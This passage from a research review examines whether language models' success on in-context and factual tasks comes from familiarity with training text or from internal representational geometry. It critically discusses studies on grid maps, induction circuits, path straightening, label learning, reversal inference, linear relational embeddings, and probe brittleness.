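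## Tasks learned from the prompt and experiments that alter geometry

In-context learning lets researchers set tasks that no training text can have covered. For example, they can choose links between words at random just before a test, then write a prompt in which "apple" is next to "sand" and "sand" is next to "opera". The model's weights don't change as it reads, so it has to learn the links from the prompt. It cannot have stored the answers in advance, because there are about 2.6 trillion ways to place 16 words on a four-by-four grid, even if rotations and reflections aren't counted separately.

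Success on a task learned from the prompt counts against any familiarity account that relies on stored answers or on how often the items occur together. But a model may still have learned general ways of using a prompt from training text full of lists, repetitions and worked examples, so scores alone don't settle whether familiarity or geometry explains the success. Researchers who have looked inside the models disagree about whether the geometry helps produce the answers.

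### Words on an invented map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "milk" at random on a square grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words it visited, in order. The model had to continue the walk, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to neighbours of the current word.

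The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent part of the walk and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With 1,400 words of context, the points in a late layer formed a recognisable grid. In another test, they arranged ten fruits and vegetables in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, and listed random pairs of neighbours. The two words were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring.

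To measure the fit between the hidden states and the invented map, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖² over all linked pairs of words (i, j),

where h_i is the average hidden state for word i. Suppose that "apple" is linked to "car" and "car" to "sand", and that their states lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If "car" and "sand" trade places, it rises to 4 + 1 = 5, because "apple" and "car" are now further apart.

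As the context grew, accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply, and the turning point came later on larger grids. The energy fell over the same period and reached its minimum shortly before the steep rise began. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first and can then make valid predictions. They call the reorganisation sudden and compare it to the emergent abilities that appear with scale, although here a single model gains the ability partway through a prompt.

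They also considered whether the model was just repeating neighbours it had already seen. For comparison, they calculated the accuracy of an ideal copier that knows a word's neighbours as soon as the word has appeared once. With n words and a context of length l, its expected accuracy is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

On a 25-word grid, this gives an accuracy of 87% after 50 words. Llama's accuracy followed neither this curve nor the one for a copier that needs each word to appear twice. That rules out an ideal copier, but a less confident one that needs many repetitions might also improve slowly at first and then faster.

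New relations given in the prompt did not always replace the old meanings of words. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new order on a ring, the two main directions of the hidden states kept the calendar order, which must come from the training text. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. Yet with enough context the model predicted the new neighbours well, so the dominant geometry did not determine its answers.

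### Is the map a by-product?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), a post on the blog track of a machine-learning conference, offers a simpler explanation of the grid results. Induction heads copy the word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Every two consecutive words in a random walk are neighbours on the grid, so the copied word is always a valid next step. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. Together, the two kinds of head form an induction circuit.

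To test this, the researchers switched off heads in Llama-3.1-8B and ran the grid task again.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Preserved |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Switching off induction heads cut accuracy by more than half even though the model kept its map, which counts against a simple geometric account.

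The post also explains how a map could form without serving any purpose. Suppose that each word starts with a random vector e_i and that previous-token heads mix in the average of its neighbours:

new vector for word i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i.

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so before mixing, the cosine between any two words' vectors is about 0. On a ring of ten words, one round of mixing raises it to about 0.67 for neighbours and 0.17 for words two places apart, but it stays near 0 for words further apart. The researchers applied the same step to random vectors for the 16 words on the grid, and a plot of the results showed a clear grid.

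This explanation has gaps, some of which the post acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Real heads also transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it. Switching off previous-token heads damaged both the map and the copying circuit, so the resulting loss of accuracy fits either explanation. Park and colleagues had also found in a preliminary test that changing the hidden states along the main directions affected the model's ability to name valid neighbours. The map may therefore contribute to the model's accuracy, although the copying circuit seems to account for most of it.

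Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate at once. They mixed walks from two graphs in one prompt and found that, at intermediate proportions, the hidden states contained maps of both graphs in perpendicular sets of directions. Patching in late-layer states from another run almost fully transferred that run's preference for one graph over the other. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs shifted the predictions as intended, but other vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels did not.

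The added-vector result is the strongest part of this evidence because of its controls. Patching a late-layer state is weaker evidence because that state already contains much of the coming prediction, so patching it would transfer the preference whether the model had used a map or copied a pair of words. Finding two maps is not decisive either, since mixing each word with its neighbours from both walks might produce both. Kowalyshyn and colleagues believe that purely local copying would have trouble explaining the pattern, but their experiment doesn't seem to rule out copying combined with this kind of mixing.

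If the model has learned a usable map, it should be able to use it for tasks other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation inert in a given context if a probe can read it but the model does not use it there.

In their first experiment, the models continued a walk reliably when it was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a new reply. The hidden states matched the map about equally well in both cases, perhaps slightly better in the second. Longer walks didn't solve the problem. An induction circuit could explain the difference. Formatting tokens separate a new reply from the last word of the walk, so the circuit no longer has that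 word to match.

The second experiment depended more directly on the map. After a walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", each showing only the starting word and the resulting word. The model then had to apply the rule from a new starting square. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right for one-step and two-step rules. Guessing a neighbour seen in the walk would give about 30% on the one-step rule. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so applying the rule was not the main problem. The words' hidden states also matched the map less well in the examples than in the walk.

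Lepori and colleagues also tested leading commercial reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps. These models solved the tasks only some of the time, and when they succeeded they may not have relied on a map in their hidden states, because they could have reconstructed the grid in their written reasoning. For the open models, the results support the view that a model can form a map during a prompt without gaining a general ability to use it.

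### Straighter paths

Instead of averaging the states for each word, researchers can follow the path that the hidden states take from one token to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path bends. If x_k is the hidden state at token k, each step is

v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k,

and the curvature at that point is the angle between v_k and v_{k+1}. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has an angle of 0 degrees, while one through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees. Straightening is the drop in average curvature between the first layer and a later one. The idea is that a model can predict the next point on a straight path by continuing in the same direction.

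Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B random walks on a six-by-six grid, followed by short test walks that had not appeared in the prompt. With a long context, the model scored neighbouring words on the grid higher than other words, and the paths in its middle layers became straighter. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words. But there were only five points, and any two measures that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly.

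A harder version hid the grid by assigning each square a category, such as animals or food, and showing the model one of that category's four words at each step. The researchers kept some pairs of words from neighbouring categories out of the prompt. The model still favoured these unseen transitions, although less than transitions it had seen, and its paths were again straighter than with a short context.

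A circuit that copied only exact pairs could not do this, but one that also matched similar words might, because the words on each square had similar meanings. If the prompt had shown a step from "dog" to "bread" but not from "cat" to "bread", a circuit that treats "cat" as roughly equivalent to "dog" could still predict "bread". The model would then be using similarities learned in training, so the result is compatible with a partly familiar geometry as well as with an inferred grid.

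Straightening did not occur reliably in other kinds of in-context learning. In one few-shot task, the prompt gave eight countries with their capitals as solved examples, and the model had to name the capital of another country. The paths through the formatting before each answer became steadily straighter with more examples, but the straightness of the paths through the answers did not change significantly. Other few-shot tasks showed no consistent pattern for the answers. On riddles, the paths through the answers became less straight after eight examples.

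For the few-shot tasks, the researchers analysed only sequences that the model answered correctly, so wrong answers do not explain the missing effect. They suggest that models choose among several strategies, only some of which straighten the path. Their results show that straightening accompanies success in continuing a sequence in Gemma 2, the only model they studied. The results do not show that straightening causes this success, because the researchers did not alter the hidden states.

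### Sorting sentences by invented labels

Few-shot tasks also raise the problem of familiar labels. A model asked to mark reviews as positive or negative may already know what the labels mean and learn little from the examples. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, avoided this by deriving the labels from the model's own hidden states. They computed a hidden state h for each sentence, chose a direction w, and assigned

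label = 1 if w·h > 0, otherwise 0.

For example, if h is (2, −1) and w is (1, 1), the product is 1 and the label is 1. The prompt gave the model hundreds of sentences labeled this way, and the model had to predict the label of a new one. No training text contains these labels, and most of them needn't correspond to any category that people use.

The researchers ordered the directions by how much the hidden states varied along them. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, learned labels based on the first, second, fourth and eighth directions fairly well, but did much worse with the 32nd, 128th and 512th. The examples were equally new in every case, so how often the labels appeared in training text could not explain the difference.

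Familiarity from training could still explain the result. Training text helps determine the directions along which hidden states vary most, and these may reflect distinctions that the text makes often, such as topic or style. Familiarity would then act through geometry. Xiong and colleagues did not vary the training text, so they can't tell why hidden states vary more along some directions than others. The minor directions may also give less reliable labels, because small changes in a hidden state can move a sentence across the boundary between labels.

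They also measured how the geometry of the last layer changed as the model read more examples. Accuracy correlated at 0.83 with capacity, a measure of how easily a linear boundary can separate the two classes, and at −0.87 with the number of dimensions over which each class spread. These correlations are weak evidence about cause, because a model that reliably gives different answers for two classes must have different last hidden states for them. The correlations also combine results across tasks and numbers of examples, so anything that improves with more examples will contribute to them.

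Classes can also be well separated when the model's answers are wrong. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave language models five examples of sentences labelled with emotions, then repeated the test with different examples. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, while the capacity in the last layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs separated the emotions better than a prompt that only listed the possible categories, although that prompt gave good accuracy.

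Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the readout (the unembedding step). The emotions occupied distinct regions, but the directions between those regions did not match those the model uses to choose between "joy" and "anger". When the researchers consistently swapped the labels, such as by calling joyful sentences "anger", the regions remained about as distinct as with the normal labels. The model did badly whether its answers were judged by the new labels or the old ones. Its existing associations with the words seem to have interfered, which is evidence for the familiarity account at the point where the model chooses a word.

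Xiong and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing the models' answers with those of simple learning procedures that used the same hidden states. The models' answers best matched those of a procedure that averages the examples in each class and assigns a new sentence to the class whose average is nearer. Some other procedures classified the sentences more accurately, so the hidden states contained more useful structure than the models used.

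### One error, four words

Most of these experiments measure geometry without changing it. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) changed the geometry, using a task that neuroscientists had developed to study inference in people. A session uses four nonsense words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru", and the player chooses left or right for each one. A correct choice earns $5 or $25, depending on the trial, and a wrong one earns nothing.

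The correct choices depend on a hidden context. After 15 to 32 trials, the context switches without warning and all four correct choices reverse. Suppose the correct choice for "baf" changes from left to right. A player who has learned each word separately will also make a mistake with "teq", "zir" and "dru", but one who understands that the choices reverse together can get those three right after a single mistake with "baf". The first trial with a different word after that mistake therefore tests whether the player can infer the other reversals.

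Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models received each session as text, with one line per trial, and chose whichever of "left" and "right" had the higher score. Each finished line in the prompt contained the correct choice and its reward, whatever the model had chosen (see Methods), so a switch appeared as a new line that contradicted earlier ones. In the human version, people learned of a switch by earning nothing.

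Zeng and Wang classed a session as inference-present if the model's accuracy on these test trials was significantly above chance, and as inference-absent otherwise. With 12 switches, that required at least 10 correct answers. Only 16.2% of sessions were inference-present. The share rose with model size (r = 0.83) and was higher for the commercial models they tested and for people.

In the sessions that passed, accuracy jumped to about 80% after a single sign of the switch. Zeng and Wang compare this jump with a similar one in people, but it results partly from how they selected the sessions. Their evidence against stored answers is better, because they drew new nonsense words and assigned new choices for each session. A model could not have learned from text about "baf" to reverse its choice for "teq", though it could still have learned from other text that rules sometimes reverse as a whole.

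### Does the context shift every word the same way?

To apply what it learned from "baf" to "teq", a model could represent the context in the same way for both words. Zeng and Wang tested for this with two measures from neuroscience. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to tell the contexts apart in some conditions and then faces conditions it has not seen. Here, it learns from some of the words and is tested on others, and guessing gives 0.5. The parallelism score compares directions. For each word s, the context shift is

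d_s = average state for s in context 2 − average state for s in context 1,

and the score is the average cosine between the shifts of different words.

With only two numbers per hidden state, the parallel case might look like this:

| Word | Context 1 | Context 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| baf | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| teq | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) |

The two shifts point in the same direction, so the parallelism score is 1. A classifier trained only on "baf" would separate the contexts at a height of 1, and this boundary also works for "teq".

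Suppose instead that the state for "teq" moves from (4, 0) to (6, 0). Its shift is (2, 0), which is perpendicular to the shift for "baf", so the score is 0. Both states for "teq" lie below the classifier's boundary, so it assigns both to context 1 and gets only one right. Yet an ordinary probe trained on both words can separate the contexts perfectly, for instance with the line x + 5y = 5. Good decoding alone therefore does not show that a model represents context in a reusable way.

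Parallel shifts do not guarantee generalisation either. If "teq" moved from (4, 5) to (4, 7), its shift would match that of "baf", but both of its states would lie above the boundary. Zeng and Wang therefore report both measures. The values below describe the hidden states just after the model reads a word, before it answers.

| Measure of context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
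|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |

All three differences are significant. The change in parallelism is modest, about the same as reducing the typical angle between shifts from 66 to 60 degrees. Classifiers could identify the word itself almost perfectly in both groups, so sessions with inference did not just represent everything more clearly. Context measures improved most in the layers closest to the output.

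Model size could explain part of this difference, however. Larger models produced more of the inference-present sessions, and context decoding also improved with model size. Zeng and Wang tested significance by shuffling session labels across the whole collection without keeping each model's sessions together, so their test does not rule out this explanation. A comparison within inference-present sessions reduces this concern. Context geometry was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, and that result does not depend on which models contributed the most sessions.

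The main analysis used correct trials from all parts of a session, and most trials come well after a switch, when the prompt contains several lines that reveal the current context. The test of inference, however, concerns the trial right after the first such line. The values in the table therefore mainly describe how a model represents a context after seeing several lines that reveal it, rather than how it responds to a switch.

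This may explain why failing models also seemed to represent the context. Zeng and Wang measured generalisation just before each new word appeared, in a related analysis that sorted the states by context, correct choice and reward. Generalisation was 0.88 in sessions without inference and 0.91 in sessions with it. Even models that failed the test therefore had a reusable representation of context most of the time, so having one is not enough for inference unless the small difference between the two scores matters.

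### Training the geometry directly

Zeng and Wang then trained the models in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on sequences from the reversal task, in which the model learned to predict choices and rewards. In the second, which they call GeoStruct, they gave the model full task sequences but trained it only to make its hidden states more parallel, not to predict the next token.

For GeoStruct, they took the hidden state for the word in each trial and sorted these states into eight groups, according to the true context, correct choice and reward. They averaged each group and computed how the average changed when just one of the three variables changed. The context, for example, gives four such difference vectors, one for each combination of choice and reward. The training minimised

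loss = sum of (1 − cosine) over pairs of difference vectors for the same variable.

The loss is zero when a change of context always moves the state in the same direction, and likewise for the choice and the reward.

| Training | Inference-present sessions | Accuracy on the first test trial after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| GeoStruct | 43.2% | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on task sequences | 76.1% | 0.77 |

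Accuracy gives a steadier comparison than the share of sessions passed. GeoStruct raised accuracy by 0.18 and fine-tuning by 0.32. Without training, the models did worse than guessing because they tended to keep following the old rule.

The GeoStruct result is unusual because the training never rewarded the models for choosing "left" or "right". Better geometry may not be what improved inference, though, because GeoStruct did more than encourage parallel directions. Training updated the models' weights on full sessions of the task, which exposed them to its format and its reversals. The researchers also grouped the states by their true context, which is what the model has to infer.

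GeoStruct's other labels may also have taught the model the task. The training acted on the hidden state for the word, before the choice and reward appeared in the text, so grouping these states by the correct choice supplied information about the answer the model was about to need. To make the groups differ in consistent directions, the model may have had to learn to work out the context and the correct choice from earlier lines. The parallel geometry could then have been a result of learning the task.

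In the most useful control, Zeng and Wang applied GeoStruct to only some of the layers. Training the geometry of the lower layers raised accuracy on the first test trial by 0.048, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The gain was 0.166 for the middle layers and 0.206 for the higher ones. All of these models read task sequences and trained with the same kinds of label, so the text and labels alone cannot explain the larger gains.

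This does not fully separate geometry from task training. A loss can change only the layers it is computed from and those below them, so the higher-layer version could adjust nearly the whole network, while the lower-layer version had fewer weights to adjust. The lower layers may also be unable to infer the context, in which case they would have learned little from the labels.

Zeng and Wang also checked the measurements by comparing the geometry with that of scrambled hidden states, equalising the lengths of the states, and removing features that responded strongly to a single variable. These checks make it less likely that the difference between sessions was an artifact, but they do not test why GeoStruct improved the choices. Zeng and Wang report no run of GeoStruct with shuffled labels, which would have removed the information about context and choice while keeping the text and the amount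 of training the same.

Fine-tuning's larger gain may reflect familiarity with the task's procedure, but not memorisation of the test items. Zeng and Wang used different nonsense words and new sequences for training and testing. The models were still trained on the tested skill, because the loss included trials on which they had to apply a rule reversal to other words. It left out only the first trial after each switch, when nothing yet indicated that the rule had changed. Zeng and Wang also kept the checkpoint that did best at inference on a separate set of words.

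The geometry also changed, although the fine-tuning objective did not include this. In the analysis by context, choice and reward, cross-condition generalisation for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. We would expect these increases if practice improved inference by reorganising the hidden states, as in mediation, but also if practice changed the geometry and the choices separately.

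The difference between 43.2% and 76.1% favours neither account, because fine-tuning trained the readout along with the hidden states, while GeoStruct gave the model no information about which direction should lead to the word "left". Kirsanov and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter a great deal. More parallel geometry also did not reliably come with better inference. GeoStruct on the higher layers raised their parallelism to about 0.87, well above the fine-tuned models' average of 0.638 over all layers, but it improved accuracy less than fine-tuning did. This comparison is rough because the two parallelism figures cover different layers.

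Two more versions of GeoStruct would help show whether parallel geometry explains the gain in inference. One would shuffle the labels. If it also improved inference, exposure to the sequences would be enough to explain the gain. The other would use the true labels to separate the contexts without requiring parallel shifts. If it worked as well as GeoStruct, the information in the labels would explain the gain, and parallelism would be unnecessary. Researchers could also disrupt only the parallel arrangement of the fine-tuned models' hidden states. If the models then went back to relearning each word separately, fine-tuning would have improved inference through that arrangement.

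## Studies that measure familiarity and representation together

Zeng and Wang changed the geometry of Llama and Qwen models, but outsiders cannot count what was in their pre-training text because the developers do not publish it. The corpus studies counted text but did not examine hidden states. A smaller group of studies measures familiarity and representation in the same models. Some test whether exposure shapes geometry, and others compare how well exposure and geometry each predict a model's behaviour.

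### Frequent facts and linear maps

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single rule that turns the hidden state for any subject (France) into the hidden state from which the model produces the answer (Paris). Such a rule is a linear relational embedding. It has the form

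o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, o is the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, W is a matrix and b is a vector. The model applies many layers of nonlinear computation between s and o, so nothing guarantees that one W and one b will work for every country.

The researchers estimated W from eight examples per relation. For each example they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of the remainder, o − Ws. If each hidden state were a single number, W would be a slope. For example, if o is 7 when s is 3, and o rises by 2 for every unit added to s, then W = 2 and b = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1.

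Their main measure, the causality score, tests the map by intervening in the model. Suppose the model says Miles Davis plays the "trumpet" when o is 7, and would say "guitar" if o were 11. Under the map, raising o by 4 requires raising s by 2. The researchers calculated this change with an approximate inverse of W, added it to the hidden state for Miles Davis and ran the rest of the model. The score is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. They also checked how often the map and the model gave the same answer, but trusted this less because early checkpoints often give the same word to every question, which makes them easy to match.

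Merullo and colleagues measured exposure by counting how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. They searched about 2 trillion tokens batch by batch for roughly 10,000 terms, which gave them a separate count for each of eight OLMo checkpoints. For GPT-J, they had to use counts from the whole corpus.

In the OLMo models, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with the number of times subject and answer appeared together. The correlation was only 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the answer. Kandpal and colleagues had found something similar for accuracy, which depended on documents that mentioned both. Merullo and colleagues also looked for the count above which the average causality score exceeded 0.9:

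| Model | Approximate co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

Both counts and causality scores tend to rise during training, so they could correlate without being connected. But after only 41 billion tokens, relations that had passed the threshold already had high scores, which makes this explanation unlikely. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many examples as the larger one to reach the threshold, which suggests that exposure alone does not determine geometry. This evidence is tentative because it comes from only three models.

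Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because they could not afford to retrain the models on altered text. Common relations may also appear in a more consistent format than rare ones. For instance, countries and their largest cities often appear in lists with a fixed format, which could make the relation easier to represent regardless of how often it appears.

In the final OLMo-7B model, the causality score and accuracy with five examples in the prompt differed by 11 percentage points on average. The relation between stars and their constellations was an exception, with 84% accuracy but a causality score of only 44%. These pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average. A single linear map is therefore not necessary for answering such questions, though some other arrangement of the hidden states may be.

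The researchers then reversed the problem and estimated frequency from geometry. They trained a regression on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. Using scores from the linear maps, the regression estimated how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten for 65% of answers. That fell to 42% when it used only the model's accuracy and the probability the model gave to the right answer, and guessing the average frequency achieved 31%. The advantage of the linear-map scores was less consistent for subject–answer pairs. Still, measures of geometry evidently contain information about exposure that the model's output probabilities do not, so a probe that predicts success may do so partly by detecting familiarity.

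### Where a circle of months comes from

Merullo and colleagues show that geometry follows frequency but not why it takes a particular shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape mathematically for word embedding models. These are much simpler than language models. They give each word one fixed vector, and they learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The derivation starts from a score for each pair of words,

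M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other and P_i P_j is what it would be by chance. The score is zero if the words are unrelated. Earlier work had shown that the trained vectors follow the main eigenvectors of the table of scores, which are the patterns that account for most of it.

In real text, the score for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. They prove that when this symmetry holds, the vectors must take the form of waves.

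The four seasons give a small example. Suppose that each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite one. Apart from a pattern that is the same for all four, the table contains just one cosine wave and one sine wave. The resulting vectors are

winter (0.71, 0), spring (0, 0.71), summer (−0.71, 0), autumn (0, −0.71).

These are four evenly spaced points on a circle, in the right order, although the calculation used only how often the words occur together. Months form a circle in the same way. Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve, and weaker, faster waves add ripples to it.

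Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in the hidden states of large language models, but their proof does not cover such models. In one of their examples, the circle formed by the months becomes more regular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month. The proof leaves this change out because a fixed table of word pairs can't account for it.

They also tested what happens without direct exposure by removing every score that paired two months from a table computed from English Wikipedia, then deriving 1,000-dimensional vectors from the table. The months, excluding "May", still formed a circle in the correct order. Other seasonal words supplied the information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen"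 were not.

A pair with a count of zero can still get its geometry from the training text, as in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' graphs. In the altered table, "March" and "September" have a count of zero, yet the text determines where they lie relative to each other. Karkada and colleagues explain how text can produce geometry, which is the first half of the mediation described at the start. They did not test the second half, whether models with a better circle answer more questions about months correctly.

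### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

If the arrangement of hidden states comes from training text, it may break down for inputs that don't resemble that text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* with true and false statements, which probes can often distinguish using a model's hidden states. They studied ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four sets of factual statements and questions.

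They altered the statements in five ways: they added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statement, rearranged it into the word order used by Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated it into French or Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered set, so a low score means that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that a probe trained on ordinary wording had failed to transfer.

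Haller and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

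The researchers measured familiarity with perplexity and checked this measure against OLMo's public training text. For 12 versions of one dataset, they compared average perplexity with how often, on average, each six-token sequence occurred in that text. The correlation was −0.69, so perplexity tracks the counts but is not a close substitute for them. When they repeated the analysis for OLMo using the counts instead of perplexity, the probes again did worse on less familiar wording.

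On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slopes for five of the models, with more negative slopes indicating a steeper fall.

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
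| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that separation degrades in every model, but the Gemma results hardly support this. Both Gemma slopes on MMLU are positive, though neither is clearly different from zero. The sizes of the slopes are also hard to interpret. The researchers call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, so it cannot go below −1.

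The fall in the other models may not be due to unfamiliarity alone. Typing errors break words into odd fragments, so a model may fail to identify the words. The method could also exaggerate the loss by missing information that is still present in another layer or at another token. The researchers chose the layer where the probe did best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones too. They also examined only the last token, and in Yoda's word order the last word may not be the one that makes the statement true or false.

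Some of Haller and colleagues' results are evidence against resemblance to training text being the whole explanation. Translation sharply reduced the AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B without a measurable rise in perplexity. Exam topics with low perplexity were also not reliably more robust. US history questions degraded sharply despite their low perplexity, while electrical engineering questions, which had higher perplexity, held up well. Haller and colleagues suggest that more training text on a topic may therefore do little to improve robustness. That inference is weak, because a topic's average perplexity also depends on how its questions are written. A long history question in ordinary prose may have low perplexity even if the training text contains little about the events.

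They also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, and Llama-3.1-8B's judgements got worse on unfamiliar wording too. Geometry and behaviour therefore declined together as familiarity fell. This is consistent with familiarity affecting behaviour through geometry, but damage to the input could have harmed both separately.

### Languages with little training text

Languages that appear rarely in a model's training text are a less artificial kind of unfamiliar input. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) applies to them an old idea from cognitive science, that learning transfers between things a learner represents as similar. It finds that models' internal representations of Indo-European languages largely reproduce the languages' family tree, with languages from the same branch close together. Models whose representations match the similarities between languages more closely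 also score higher on XNLI, a multilingual test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

On this account, a model that has seen little Catalan could use what it learned from Spanish, because its hidden states for the two languages are close together. It would then handle Catalan better than one would predict from the amount of Catalan in its training text. But it would still depend on that text, which would have to include Spanish.

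The correlation is weak evidence that the geometry causes the transfer. A model trained on more text in more languages would probably have both a clearer family tree and better scores. Related languages also share many words, which could help a model directly. Researchers could learn more by testing within one model whether a rare language's closeness to a related, more common language predicts accuracy, after accounting for the amount of text in the rare language and the vocabulary the two share.

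### Hidden states against the words of the prompt

Other researchers have compared familiarity and geometry more directly by predicting a model's behaviour both from its hidden states and from the text of the question. This comparison matters because a probe can score well without detecting anything the model has worked out. For example, if a question mentions a year that falls after the model's training ended, a classifier that sees only the year can predict that the model will fail.

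For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 questions, including some about obscure facts from before the models' training ended, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The model Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave confident wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations, to the other 402.

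Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and compared them with four classifiers that used only features of the question. The simplest classifier used the question's words. The other three used features such as its length and the year it mentioned. Two of those three also used its subject area, and one of those two added its expected difficulty. The table shows the probe's gain in accuracy over the best of the four classifiers, in percentage points.

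| What the probe predicted | Gain over question features |
|---|---|
| Correctness, all questions | +2.4 |
| Correctness, facts from before the cutoff | +3.0 |
| Correctness, obscure facts only | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | +7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, facts from after the cutoff | +9.6 |

The gains for correctness are no larger than the variation between test runs. They may also be slightly inflated, because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four classifiers for the comparison. Qwen's hidden states therefore added little or nothing to predictions of correctness made from the question alone.

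The gain for refusals is more secure but less surprising, because the model itself produces the refusal and its last hidden state must encode that decision in some form. Nearly all the refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponds to that opening. Kazei pushed the hidden states for 30 wrongly answered questions along this direction. With a push slightly smaller than the states' own length, 97% of the new answers began with refusal wording, but only 30% became refusals. Supplying the opening words without changing the hidden states had about the same effect. The direction controls how the answer begins, but this is not enough to explain an ability.

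For predicting correctness on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the Llama 3.2 3B probe gained 24.9 points over question features, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for a larger Qwen model. As a possible explanation, Kazei points to a stage in Llama's later training that taught it to refuse questions it tended to get wrong.

None of the four classifiers had any measure of exposure, so this large gain is not clear evidence for geometry over familiarity. A classifier trained on the words of several hundred questions has little way of telling a famous film from a forgotten one. A model's hidden state may well carry that information, since Merullo and colleagues could estimate word frequencies from geometry. Llama's probe could therefore be detecting how familiar the subject is. Researchers could test this with OLMo by adding counts from its training text to the comparison.

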